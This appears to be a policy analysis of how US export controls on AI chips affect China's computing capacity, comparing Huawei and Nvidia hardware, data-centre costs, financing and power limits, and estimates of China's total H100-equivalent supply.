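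Meituan's engineers had to divide the work among the chips in six different ways to make up for each chip's weakness. The company says it never had to return the run to an earlier saved state, but it has not disclosed how long the run took or how much time it lost to failures. Outside tests rank LongCat near smaller models such as Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Even so, Meituan, which makes no chips and isn't one of China's leading AI laboratories, has apparently completed a large training run without Nvidia's chips.

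A stronger model would need more computing power. Cunningham estimates that Kimi K3, Moonshot AI's recent model, took about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, assuming its training data matched LongCat's. A cluster of 50,000 Ascend 950DTs could do that in about 49 days (range 33 to 146), while 50,000 Nvidia GB300s could in theory do it in about five. Epoch AI's model puts Huawei's 2026 production of the 950DT at 320,000, so one such cluster would take nearly a sixth of the year's supply. DeepSeek and Moonshot still appear to reserve Nvidia chips for their most important training runs. The November 2026 rule on rented computing power makes that harder, which adds to the pressure to use Huawei's chips for pre-training too.

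### Do controls speed up self-sufficiency?

Critics see this pressure as the controls' main flaw. *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* (Castro, 2026) argues that the controls protected Huawei from foreign competition and persuaded Chinese firms to build on technology that Washington cannot take away. Castro heads ITIF, whose funders include corporations. Jensen Huang of Nvidia says the controls forced Nvidia to cede a $50 billion market to Huawei. Both men have reasons to want more sales, but the mechanism they describe is plausible and predates their lobbying.

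*China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, a CSIS paper by Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell, describes how export controls gave Chinese companies their own reason to buy domestic chips. Beijing had pressed them to do so for decades, but they resisted because foreign chips were better. The controls made them fear losing access to those chips. Chinese firms' share of the country's market for chipmaking equipment rose from 10% to 15% before the controls tightened to 25% in 2024 and 35% in 2025, above the government's target of 30%. CSIS thinks much of this gain was in equipment for older kinds of chip.

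AI chips show a similar shift. Nvidia had 34% of the Chinese market in the first half of 2026, with 678,000 chips, and Huawei had 28%, according to IDC figures in The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* (2026). The Taiwanese trade publication DIGITIMES put the combined share of all Chinese suppliers above 50% in July (Li (2026), *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*). In one optimistic forecast, they supply 90% of the market (Tom's Hardware, *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*).

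Domestic chipmakers' share can rise even when total supply grows slowly. Nvidia's shipments fell by about 530,000 from a year earlier, while Huawei's rose by at most 270,000. IDC's growth rates imply that China's total shipments of AI chips rose only about 5%, from roughly 1.9 million to 2 million. IDC did not say which products Nvidia's figure covers or whether it includes smuggled chips, so the true domestic share is uncertain.

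Defenders of the controls compare China's output with America's. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that Nvidia's best chip was about five times as powerful as Huawei's best in December 2025 and would be 17 times as powerful by late 2027. It expected Huawei's total output of computing power to fall from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027, even under aggressive assumptions about production. Feith told the Senate that China is failing to become self-sufficient in the most advanced chips, and that it came to dominate solar panels, batteries and drones, industries on which America imposed no comparable controls.

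These examples show that China can build an industry without being cut off from foreign suppliers, but they don't show that a cutoff has no effect. The widening gap isn't decisive either, because Nvidia's rapid growth would have widened it anyway. Huawei can take over much of its home market while producing less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia, so both sides can be right about the present. They disagree about whether a protected Huawei will eventually catch up. Epoch AI thinks it is unlikely to by 2030, but says much less about later years.

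China had also decided on self-sufficiency well before 2022, so the controls mainly added willing customers for Chinese chips. It began its largest programme for the chip industry in 2014 and 2015, and has since put an estimated $150 billion of public money into it. The target was for Chinese factories to supply 70% of the country's chips by the end of 2025, but they reached about 30%. Huawei released CANN in 2018, four years before the first broad chip controls. Subsidies may have grown after the controls, since Reuters reported in late 2022 that Beijing was preparing a further package of more than 1 trillion yuan ($143 billion).

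Extra customers do little to raise Huawei's output while it is short of memory. Xu says Huawei cannot meet demand even within China. As long as Huawei can sell every chip it makes, less competition from Nvidia mainly raises its prices and profits. Higher profits can pay for new factories, so any speed-up in production should appear only after several years. By the same reasoning, allowing more Nvidia sales now would give Chinese laboratories more computing power without taking much business from Huawei.

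Beijing may not let Nvidia take that business anyway. It refused the H20 and has since held up imports of the much stronger H200. The Council on Foreign Relations judged in 2025 that the H20 refusal was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to obtain better chips, but holding up the H200 too looks more like a real preference for Chinese chips, which American sales would not easily reverse.

### Evidence from patents

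Economists have tried to measure how American restrictions affect Chinese innovation, mostly by comparing restricted firms with similar unrestricted ones before and after the restriction. This method, called difference-in-differences, attributes any change in the gap between the groups to the restriction. Its main weakness is that the US government does not choose firms at random and may target companies whose research was already about to speed up or slow down.

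Two studies reached conflicting results on how the Entity List, the American trade blacklist, affects innovation by Chinese firms. *Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, De Nicola and colleagues, 2024), a World Bank paper, found that being put on the list reduced the number and quality of a firm's patents, though the effect was smaller for firms that started with more patents. *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* (Zhang, Lee and Lou, 2025) found that it significantly raised patent applications and research spending among companies on China's stock exchanges from 2017 to 2022. Different samples may explain part of the disagreement. Huawei is not on a stock exchange, so the second sample leaves out the most important case.

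Two other studies look at technologies instead of blacklisted firms. CEPA, a think tank, cites research finding that controls on goods with military uses between 2007 and 2019 led Chinese manufacturers to produce more high-quality innovations. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) compares patent applications in restricted and unrestricted fields. American applications in China fell by 12% to 40% in restricted fields relative to unrestricted ones, while Chinese inventors' domestic applications did not fall significantly. American firms apparently became less willing to file in China, where a patent application reveals how an invention works.

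These studies mostly cover restrictions from before October 2022, and patents are a poor guide to chip production. A firm can file many more patents while most of the memory chips it makes are still defective. The studies that find more innovation make it plausible that controls encourage Chinese research, but they can't show how many AI chips that research will lead to, or when.

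## Spending more on weaker hardware, and limits on money and electricity

Chinese developers that rely on Huawei's chips have to spend more on chips, buildings and electricity to get the same computing capacity (capital deepening). This works only while they have money and electricity to spare, and governments can restrict both.

### CloudMatrix: 384 chips in one system

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, introduced in 2025, joins 384 Ascend 910C chips into one system, while Nvidia's comparable GB200 NVL72 joins 72 Blackwell chips in a single rack. A 910C does about a third as much arithmetic as a Blackwell, but Huawei uses five times as many chips, so its system is faster than Nvidia's. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, call Huawei a generation behind in chips but arguably a generation ahead in connecting them.

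Connecting so many chips takes a lot of extra equipment. Twelve of the system's 16 racks hold the Ascends, and the other four hold only switches, which route data between chips. *StrataCL* (2026), a paper on communication software for these systems, describes two levels of switches, one connecting the eight chips inside each server and the other connecting the 48 servers. Each server contains seven switch chips, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), so there are 336 outside the switch racks. The system also needs 6,912 optical transceivers, or 18 for every Ascend, to turn electrical signals into light and back. Nvidia uses copper cables inside its rack. It announced an optical system of 256 chips in 2022 but dropped it because it was too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable.

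The table's specifications come from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*, and its prices come from ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?*. ChinaTalk estimates that the prices could be off by about 10%. A PFLOP/s is a million billion operations per second, measured here with 16-bit numbers.

| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 | Ratio |
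|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 300 PFLOP/s | 180 PFLOP/s | 1.7 |
| Memory bandwidth | 1,229 TB/s | 576 TB/s | 2.1 |
| Power | 559 kW | 145 kW | 3.9 |
| Price | $8 million | $2.6 million | 3.1 |
| Price per PFLOP/s | $26,700 | $14,400 | 1.8 |
| Price per TB/s of memory bandwidth | $6,500 | $4,500 | 1.4 |
| Power per PFLOP/s | 1.9 kW | 0.8 kW | 2.3 |

For the same amount of arithmetic, a buyer of CloudMatrix systems pays nearly twice as much as a buyer of Nvidia systems and uses more than twice the electricity. These figures assume that both systems run at peak speed, and idle time can widen the gap. If a CloudMatrix cluster reached 25% of its peak on a training run and an Nvidia cluster reached 35%, the arithmetic actually done would cost 2.6 times as much on the CloudMatrix cluster.

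Idle time is likely to grow as Huawei connects more chips. According to Epoch AI, all 384 chips in a CloudMatrix can send data at full speed at once, though each sends only 400 gigabytes per second, compared with 900 in Nvidia's rack. Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, will join up to 8,192 chips, too many for a network of that kind. It puts 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and eight pods in the system. Neighbouring chips have fast, direct links, but data for distant chips passes through shared links that can become congested, leaving chips waiting. Huawei advertises that each chip can send one terabyte per second into the network, but has not published how fast the data reaches the other end.

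Programmers can reduce the waiting by placing the parts of a model that communicate most on neighbouring chips. Some models suit large systems, especially those that divide their parameters among many "experts" and send each token to only a few. Spreading the experts over many chips means each chip stores and runs less of the model. Most messages between the chips are tiny, so link speed matters less. Nvidia's customers have a similar problem outside the rack, where each chip's bandwidth drops from 900 to 100 gigabytes per second, but Nvidia's stronger chips can keep more of the work inside the rack.

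### Paying for arithmetic or for memory

Huawei has not published a price for the Ascend 950DT, the version with fast memory. Epoch AI assumes $20,000, and about $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. How much more the Huawei buyer pays depends on what the buyer needs:

| | Ascend 950DT | B300 | Nvidia's advantage per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit arithmetic | 2 PFLOP/s | 13.5 PFLOP/s | 3.4 times |
| 8-bit arithmetic | 0.5 H100e | 2.5 H100e | 2.5 times |
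| Memory bandwidth | 4 TB/s | 8 TB/s | none |

Developers often use 4-bit numbers to run models, and most frontier training uses 8-bit numbers. Memory bandwidth usually determines how fast a chip generates answers, and Huawei's 950DT and Nvidia's B300 both provide 0.2 gigabytes per second per dollar. That tie depends on the assumed price of the 950DT and would disappear if Huawei charged $30,000. The comparison also counts only the price of the chips. Two 950DTs match the bandwidth of one B300, but they need two places in a server, with cabling and cooling for both. Epoch AI expects the 950DTs that ship in 2026 to have 96 gigabytes of memory each, so a pair would hold 192 gigabytes, a third less than one B300.

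Huawei's disadvantage in arithmetic per dollar is fairly new. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) compares chips at their release prices. In 2022 the Ascend 910B was about a third as fast as Nvidia's H100 and cost about a third as much, so the two did about the same arithmetic per dollar. By 2024 Nvidia's B200 did 2.2 times as much per dollar as Huawei's 910C. A Chinese developer that matches an American rival's budget therefore falls further behind with each generation.

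Few Chinese developers can buy a B300 for $40,000, however. At the markup that smuggled B300 systems fetched in October 2026, a chip would cost about $187,000, or $75,000 per H100e, compared with $40,000 per H100e for Huawei's 950DT. The 950DT is then cheaper even for arithmetic, provided that a developer can get enough of the chips.

DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia, according to people cited in a Bloomberg report summarised by TechNode (2026). They would cost $3.2 billion at Epoch AI's assumed price. DeepSeek wants them for running models and has no plans to train on them, which fits a chip with competitive memory but slower arithmetic than its rivals. The order equals half the number Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, and the delivery date depends on Huawei's output.

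### What a whole site costs

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, shows the cost of weaker chips at the scale of a large site. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that it has 81,000 H100e, uses up to 170 megawatts for its computing equipment and cost $6.4 billion:

- $6.4 billion ÷ 81,000 ≈ $79,000 per H100e.
- 170 megawatts ÷ 81,000 ≈ 2.1 kilowatts per H100e.

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) covers a Texas site where OpenAI uses Nvidia B200s and B300s. Its 1,019,000 H100e cost $31.2 billion and use up to 824 megawatts, or about $31,000 and 0.8 kilowatts each. Horinger needs about 2.6 times as much money and power per H100e. Abilene is far larger, but size doesn't explain the difference. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* lists Meta's site at Aiken, with 147,000 H100e on 129 megawatts (0.9 kilowatts each), and Anthropic's at Lake Mariner, with 293,000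 on 210 megawatts (0.7 kilowatts each).

The ratio for cost equals the ratio for power because, according to its *Methodology*, Epoch AI estimates cost by multiplying every site's power by $38 billion per gigawatt, whatever the hardware. The $79,000 figure is therefore the power figure converted into dollars and is not based on what Huawei's chips cost.

A separate estimate uses ChinaTalk's prices. Horinger has about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs, which would fill 273 CloudMatrix systems and cost $2.2 billion. Construction in China costs about $6 million per megawatt, which adds $1 billion. The total of $3.2 billion is about $40,000 per H100e. The same method gives about $22,500 per H100e for Blackwell racks in an American building, with construction at $10 million per megawatt. By this estimate, Horinger costs about 1.8 times as much per H100e as an American site. The estimate leaves out Horinger's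 older chips and the network between systems, and Huawei has since raised its prices.

The power figure is also uncertain. Epoch AI measures the cooling equipment in satellite images, works out how much electricity use it could support, and infers the number of chips from Huawei's sales. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, a Spanish press account, reports two checks on the power figure, a substation with a capacity of 304 megawatts and backup generators with a capacity of 230 megawatts. Both exceed the current figure of 170 megawatts, as expected at a site still adding buildings. On 6 November, Epoch AI cut its estimate of Horinger's computing power from 89,000 to 81,000 H100e.

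The extra electricity costs very little compared with the hardware. At 70% of full power and ChinaTalk's industrial prices of 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in China and 9 in the US, an H100e uses about $770 of electricity a year at Horinger and $450 at Abilene.

ChinaTalk compared hypothetical American and Chinese sites, each of 400 megawatts, over three years. It assumed that memory speed limits how much arithmetic the chips can do, which favours Huawei. The American site does about 1.9 times as much work, because a site of that size can power 2,154 Nvidia racks but only 520 Huawei CloudMatrix systems. But the Chinese site costs about $6.9 billion and the American one about $10.4 billion, so each unit of work costs only about 30% more in China. By ChinaTalk's figures, a Chinese site using H200s would cost about $16.6 billion, or 75% more per unit of work than the American one, although ChinaTalk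 says the two would give about the same performance per dollar.

To match Abilene with sites like Horinger, a Chinese company would need about 2.1 gigawatts and 1.3 million 910Cs. It would probably run out of chips before money, since 1.3 million is close to the 1.5 million chips of all kinds that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

### Why spending faster buys less

A single laboratory can often buy more chips at roughly the normal price by taking them from other customers. A whole country can't, because somebody has to build new factories and train people to run them. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation might change the world economy, includes a formula for this adjustment cost. Rearranged to show the average price of new computing capacity as a multiple of the normal price, it is

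multiple = [(1 + ax)^χ − 1] ÷ (χax)

- x is the capacity added in a year as a share of the existing stock.
- a sets how much the speed of expansion matters.
- χ (chi) sets how steeply costs rise. Epoch AI considers values above 2, so that total cost rises faster than the square of the speed.

With a = 1 and χ = 3, chosen here for illustration, the multiples are:

| Capacity added in a year | Average price of new capacity |
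|---|---|
| 10% of the stock | 1.1 times normal |
| 50% | 1.6 times |
| 100% | 2.3 times |
| 200% | 4.3 times |

If a country's existing chips would cost $1 billion at normal prices, tripling its stock within a year would cost $8.7 billion. Spreading the same purchases evenly over two years would cost $3.9 billion, ignoring wear and any fall in chip prices. A restricted country can therefore replace lost chips for much less if it starts early, so a restriction announced long in advance is cheaper to offset than a sudden one.

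Epoch AI also assumes that computing hardware loses about 30% of its value a year through failures and obsolescence. At that rate, a stock halves in about two years without new purchases, so a country has to keep buying hardware to maintain it.

GATE models the whole world, and Epoch AI did not estimate χ from how chip buyers behave under export controls. The costs are probably steeper for China, which cannot buy advanced processors from TSMC or HBM from South Korea. Extra money may buy hardly any extra chips for a while, because Huawei already sells all it can make.

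### Investment rules

If money can partly make up for weak chips, a government might try to restrict money too. A US Treasury rule that took effect in January 2025 bans Americans from certain investments in Chinese companies that work on advanced chips, quantum computing or AI. For AI, the ban covers companies developing systems trained with more than 10^25 operations, or 10^24 if the data are mainly biological sequences. Meituan's LongCat 2.0, trained with about 10^25 operations, is close to the general threshold, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 is probably above it. Investors must report deals involving smaller systems, down to 10^23 operations. Congress put similar rules into law in December 2025.

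The rule exempts publicly traded securities, so American funds can still buy shares in Alibaba and Tencent. They can also buy shares in younger companies once those go public, as Z.ai and MiniMax did in Hong Kong in January 2026.

There is little evidence that the rule has slowed Chinese AI. American venture investment in China had fallen steeply for years before it took effect, partly because of political tension and Beijing's own crackdown on technology companies, so we can learn little about the rule by comparing investment before and after. A better test is whether Chinese developers are short of money, and most of the large ones don't seem to be. ChinaTalk reports that Tencent cut its capital spending by a quarter in one year because it couldn't get chips, and that many Chinese data centres sit idle for lack of chips and customers. Buyers who pay more than four times the normal price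 for smuggled Nvidia systems aren't short of money either.

Losing American investors reduces these companies' computing capacity very little. The rule may matter more to start-ups without a rich parent company, and the Treasury also wanted to deny Chinese firms the advice and contacts that come with American money, though these effects are harder to measure in chips.

Finance has been a stronger limit in Southeast Asia, where banks delayed billions of dollars of data-centre loans after the November rule on rented computing power. But the lenders were reacting to a restriction on chips, and American tenants may take over the capacity.

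American developers are closer to the limit of what they can fund themselves. In June, Epoch AI projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, according to its *AI data centers* page. After that, they would have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings to keep building at the same pace. In August, Epoch AI still judged, from a study of Anthropic, that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to frontier computing. Even so, a limit on lending to data centres would affect the five companies sooner than the outbound rule affects Tencent.

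### Electricity and bans on building

Horinger needs 2.6 times as much power as Abilene for the same computing capacity, so an electricity shortage would most hurt a country with weak chips, but China has no such shortage. Its computing centres used about 170 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025, or 1.6% of the country's electricity, according to Global Times' *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals*. American data centres used about 192 billion in 2024, or 4.7%. Global Times belongs to the Chinese state and wants to show that China has the advantage, but SemiAnalysis also concluded in 2025 that China was short of chips, not electricity. Foreign governments also can't restrict China's grid.

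Power is scarcer in the United States, where developers often wait years for a grid connection, though so far they have mostly found ways around the wait. At least three of the seven American sites in OpenAI's Stargate project will burn natural gas on site, which Epoch AI expects to save time but raise the cost. For its Colossus 2 data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, xAI put gas turbines just across the state line in Mississippi, possibly to get approval faster, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026). The site is now the largest known AI data centre, with about 1.5 million H100e. The record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, so grid limits have raised costs and changed where developers build, but have not yet stopped the largest sites from getting larger. Smaller developers that can't afford their own power plants may have been held back more.

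A moratorium, or temporary ban on new data centres, is a more direct restriction. Several American counties and towns have adopted one, and Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national one in December 2025. A local ban mostly moves construction to the next county. Singapore stopped approving new data centres nationwide in 2019 and resumed in 2022 under tight limits. Many operators built instead in Johor, just across the Malaysian border, where land was also cheaper. Johor now has some of the largest clusters that Chinese firms rent.

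A national ban in the United States would be harder to escape, since few countries could quickly host hundreds of thousands of chips on one site. Existing data centres could still run, though, and their owners could replace old chips with better ones. A server with eight H200s draws about 1.3 kilowatts per H100e, including its share of the network, and a Blackwell rack draws about 0.8. Replacing H200s with Blackwell chips could therefore give a data centre about 60% more computing power on the same electricity supply. A developer short of power would pay extra for efficient chips, whereas Huawei's customers use extra power to make up for weak ones.

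### Compute taxes

Proposals to tax computing power have moved from academic papers into American politics, mainly because of fears about jobs. *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer*, from the libertarian Reason Foundation, distinguishes supporters who want to slow automation from those who want new revenue as wages shrink. The Nobel laureate economist Simon Johnson is in the first group.

A tax on AI could fall on chips and data centres, or on the services that AI companies sell. Only the first is an input restriction. Albrecht (2026), in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, points out that a ban on data centres is an extreme version of such a tax. He objects that taxing an input raises the cost of everything made with it, from drug research to weather forecasts. Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, who studied ways to tax AI for the Brookings Institution, compare a tax on these inputs to "taxing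 steel during the industrial revolution". This is a good argument against using the tax to raise money. It is weaker against people who want less AI, because they want the higher cost, and Albrecht concedes that the tax may make sense for them.

He also doubts that legislators could define taxable computing, since phones and game consoles compute too. Export rules already contain a workable definition in total processing performance (TPP), though Chinese companies use the rules' exemptions to order workstation cards for AI.

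Relocation is the bigger problem for anyone who wants to slow AI. In Epoch AI's cost model, servers and networks make up $26 billion of the $38 billion cost of each gigawatt of data centre capacity. A 25% tax on them would raise the cost of a data centre by about 17%, or $5.3 billion for a site like Abilene. A developer would have a reason to build abroad if doing so added less than that to its costs, and Albrecht expects an American tax to push training runs to Canada or the Gulf states.

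If a tax led American buyers to take fewer chips, other buyers would probably buy the rest, and the world would have about as much computing capacity as before. Nvidia has more orders than it can fill, and its output over the next year or so depends on factories and memory supplies that already exist. The tax would reduce the total only later, if lower profits led chipmakers to build fewer factories. The same applies to an American moratorium. Either policy could slow American developers quite quickly, but slowing AI training as a whole would require a tax or ban across most of the countries that can host large data centres.

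## How much computing power the controls have removed

Chinese developers have replaced some of the computing power they lost to the controls with smuggled, rented and domestic chips. The net loss is the difference between the computing power China has and the amount it would have had without the controls. Analysts can estimate how much China has by counting chips, though with wide margins of error. Estimating how much it would have had requires an assumption about how much Chinese firms would have bought.

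### Adding up the supply

In April 2026 ChinaTalk added up every source of Chinese computing power it could find and estimated a total of 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. Epoch AI put the world total at about 20 million, so Chinese firms could use roughly a seventh of it.

| Source | H100e | Running total | Running share of the world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 460,000 | 2% |
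| Huawei chips | 701,000 | 1.16 million | 6% |
| Chips from other Chinese designers | 204,000 | 1.36 million | 7% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 1.82 million | 9% |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 2.84 million | 14% |

The last column explains most of the differences between published figures. Epoch AI's figure of just over 5% matches the first two rows because it counts only Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips and leaves out smuggled ones. The customs-based count in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which gives China about 10% and the United States 72%, probably includes many smuggled chips. Adding rented chips, which are in other countries, brings China's share to 14%.

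The 15% in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) looks similar but covers only large clusters. The first two rows match Epoch AI's 5%, but they are not independent evidence for it, because ChinaTalk took its Nvidia, AMD and Huawei numbers from Epoch AI.

A large part of China's "domestic" capacity at the end of 2025, shown in the Huawei row, probably came from TSMC in Taiwan, which the controls should have stopped from supplying Huawei. ChinaTalk counts about 600,000 Ascend 910Bs, which have one processor die each, and 650,000 910Cs, which have two. Huawei needed about 1.9 million dies for these chips, and it had bought more than two million from TSMC through shell companies. However, SMIC made some of the dies in these chips, and some of TSMC's will have failed or gone unused.

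### A check from the demand side

ChinaTalk also estimated China's computing power from the work its chips do, without looking at the supply figures first, and again got 2.8 million H100e. The calculation goes as follows:

- Running finished models for chatbots, businesses, recommendations, surveillance and video keeps about 237,000 H100e busy around the clock.
- Chips that serve users are busy only about 55% of the time, so this work needs 237,000 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 431,000 H100e.
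- Training uses about 298 million chip-hours a year. A training chip works for about four months of the year at 80%, or 2,336 hours, so training needs about 128,000 H100e.
- The sum is about 558,000 H100e. ChinaTalk assumes that only 20% of all the chips China has bought are in use at a given moment, and 558,000 ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million.

The result depends almost entirely on the last step, which assumes that 20% of the chips are in use. The total is 1.9 million if the share is 30% and 5.6 million if it is 10%. The 20% is a judgement based on conversations and on the range other analysts propose.

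The last step also seems to count idle time twice, because the 431,000 and the 128,000 already include chips that are waiting for work. On average, about 271,000 chips are busy at any moment (237,000 plus about 34,000 for training), and dividing that by 20% gives only 1.4 million. The corrected method reaches 2.7 million if 10% of the chips are in use, the bottom of ChinaTalk's range. The agreement between the two estimates is therefore weak evidence for 2.8 million. The demand estimate is more useful as a minimum, since China could hardly do the work ChinaTalk describes with much less than half a million H100e.

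### Growth during 2026

The totals have risen a lot since then. By October the Institute for Progress put China's capacity at 4.6 million H100e, according to ServerNews. Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* cites the same think tank's estimate that nearly a quarter of the supply is rented and another fifth smuggled. ChinaTalk's November model implies a higher total of at least 6 million H100e, because rentals are about a fifth of China's computing power in that model and the rented clusters large enough for frontier work alone hold 1.2 million.

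The rest of the world was building quickly too. If the world's stock of AI chips has grown as fast as the quarterly chip sales that Epoch AI tracks, about 2.5-fold a year, it rose from 20 million H100e at the end of 2025 to about 43 million by the end of October. China's share would then be 11% by the Institute for Progress's count and 14% by ChinaTalk's. China's capacity has grown by at least 60%, but its share has stayed level or fallen.

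Chinese statistics also suggest that China's share of the world's AI computing power is shrinking, but they differ on how fast. China had 2,592 exaflops of AI computing power at the end of September, up 146% in a year, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* (2026). The market research firm IDC and the Chinese server maker Inspur expect 2,576.5 exaflops for 2026 as a whole, up 88%, according to Global Times' *China’s intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026*. China's share would shrink only slightly if its computing power grew by 146% a year, and faster if it grew by 88%.

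Neither source gives the number format. If the September figure counts 16-bit operations, as an official figure for June 2025 did, it equals the computing power of about 2.6 million H100s. Subtracting rented and smuggled chips from the Institute for Progress's total leaves a similar number, 2.7 million. A 2025 forecast expected China to reach 2,782 exaflops only in 2028.

### What China would have had without controls

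If China would have had 15% of the world's 20 million H100e at the end of 2025 without the controls, it would have had 3 million. It had the use of 2.84 million, including rented chips, so the shortfall is about 5%. Excluding rented chips, it had 1.82 million, and the shortfall is about 39%.

| Assumed share without controls | Capacity without controls | Shortfall, counting rented chips | Shortfall, without rented chips |
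|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 2.4 million H100e | none | 24% |
| 15% | 3.0 million H100e | 5% | 39% |
| 20% | 4.0 million H100e | 29% | 55% |

These shares are illustrative. The 15% matches China's share of the large clusters in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, but Chinese firms built those clusters partly under the controls, so the share without controls could well have been higher. The 12% is the Chinese share of projected spending by the largest American and Chinese cloud companies in 2026. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs projection of about $764 billion for the five largest American companies and about $102 billion for the four main Chinese ones.

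Including or excluding rented chips changes the result more than the assumed share does. Chinese laboratories train models on rented chips, so an estimate of what Chinese firms could do at the end of 2025 should include them. But the US government can cut off access to rented chips far more easily than to chips already in China, and it began trying to do so in November 2026. If the new rule works, the last column will become the better measure of what the controls remove.

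The margins of error are as large as the estimated effect. At the bottom of ChinaTalk's range, 1.8 million H100e, the shortfall would be 40% under the 15% assumption, even with rentals included. At the top, 4.8 million, China would have more computing power than it would have had without controls under the 20% assumption. Replacing ChinaTalk's smuggling figure with Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 H100e would eliminate the 5% shortfall.

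With a world stock of 43 million H100e and the Institute for Progress's count of 4.6 million for China, the same calculation gives a shortfall of 29% if China would have held 15% of the world stock without the controls, and 47% if it would have held 20%. ChinaTalk's implied count of 6 million gives shortfalls of 7% and 30%, almost the same as at the end of 2025. Whether the controls removed a growing share of China's computing power during 2026 therefore depends on which count is right.

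Some of the chips in the Chinese total exist because of the controls, which makes it harder still to say what an open market would have looked like. Nvidia had about 90% of the Chinese market before the controls, according to Blablová and Rahman. Without the controls, Chinese firms would presumably have bought fewer Huawei chips, so adding the lost Nvidia sales to today's domestic output would overstate what China could have had.

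The controls also leave other countries with more computing power. CNAS (2026) describes chip production as a binding constraint on how fast the world can build AI computing capacity, so a chip that does not go to China goes to another buyer. If Chinese firms had held 4 million of the 20 million H100e, the rest of the world would have had 16 million instead of about 17.2 million, or 4 times as much as China instead of about 6 times. When chips are scarce, the controls mostly move computing power from China to other countries. This helps a government that wants a lead over China, but does almost nothing to reduce the world's total.

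### Lower spending and Beijing's own block

The controls are only part of the reason that China has less computing power than the United States. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy, told a House committee in April 2026 that China's much weaker access to capital and the poorer quality of its domestic chips also contribute. Heffernan puts private AI investment in 2025 at $286 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, though Chinese state funds make up some of the difference. Chinese firms also earn less from customers. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

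However, low spending is partly a result of the controls. Tencent cut its capital budget in one year because it could not get chips, and a company that cannot buy good chips will earn less from AI services. So the 12% share in the table probably understates what Chinese firms would have bought without the controls.

Beijing's own import policy became important in 2026. The roughly 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong for its approval would add 13% to the Institute for Progress's total, which is about a third of the shortfall at an assumed share of 15%. Washington had licensed these chips for sale, so the American controls cannot be keeping them out.

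Early in 2026, forecasters expected H200 imports to supply most of China's new computing power. The Institute for Progress estimated that the January rule could permit exports of up to a million chips, nearly all H200s, with about four times the computing power of the chips China could make that year. In August the Taiwanese research firm TrendForce (2026) still called successful shipments into China "highly uncertain", and in November Nvidia halted them.

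The think tank wrote "if fulfilled", so it was describing what the rule allowed, not what Beijing would accept. It also underestimated Chinese production. Its comparison of a million H200s to four times Chinese output implies that China would make chips worth about 250,000 H100e, but Epoch AI now expects 880,000 from Huawei alone. Most of the capacity that Chinese firms gained in 2026 came from domestic chips and rented data centres abroad.

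### Signs that the limit binds

The high prices of smuggled B300s and of H200 servers suggest that Chinese developers want more computing power than they have. If they didn't, a shortfall calculated from assumed shares would mean little. Beijing's hold on imports explains part of the H200 premium, but not the high B300 prices, because B300s have never been legal to sell to China.

Chinese developers describe the same shortage. Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, told a conference in Beijing in January that American laboratories have 10 to 100 times more computing power, and that Chinese ones are "stretched to the limit just from meeting daily demand". eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) reports that Tang Jie of Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai) thought the gap might be widening because American companies keep many models to themselves.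 A journalist who visited several Chinese laboratories that spring came to a similar view in Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit*, which cites an estimate that OpenAI has about as much computing power as the whole Chinese AI industry.

Lin's factor of 10 to 100 is larger than the ratio of American to Chinese total computing power, which is closer to 6 or 7. Part of the reason is that dozens of developers share China's chips, while a few companies hold most of America's. Another part is that a laboratory using most of its chips to serve customers has few left for research, so a modest gap in total capacity becomes a large one in research. ServerNews reports that the Institute for Progress puts the American advantage in training compute at about 16 times.

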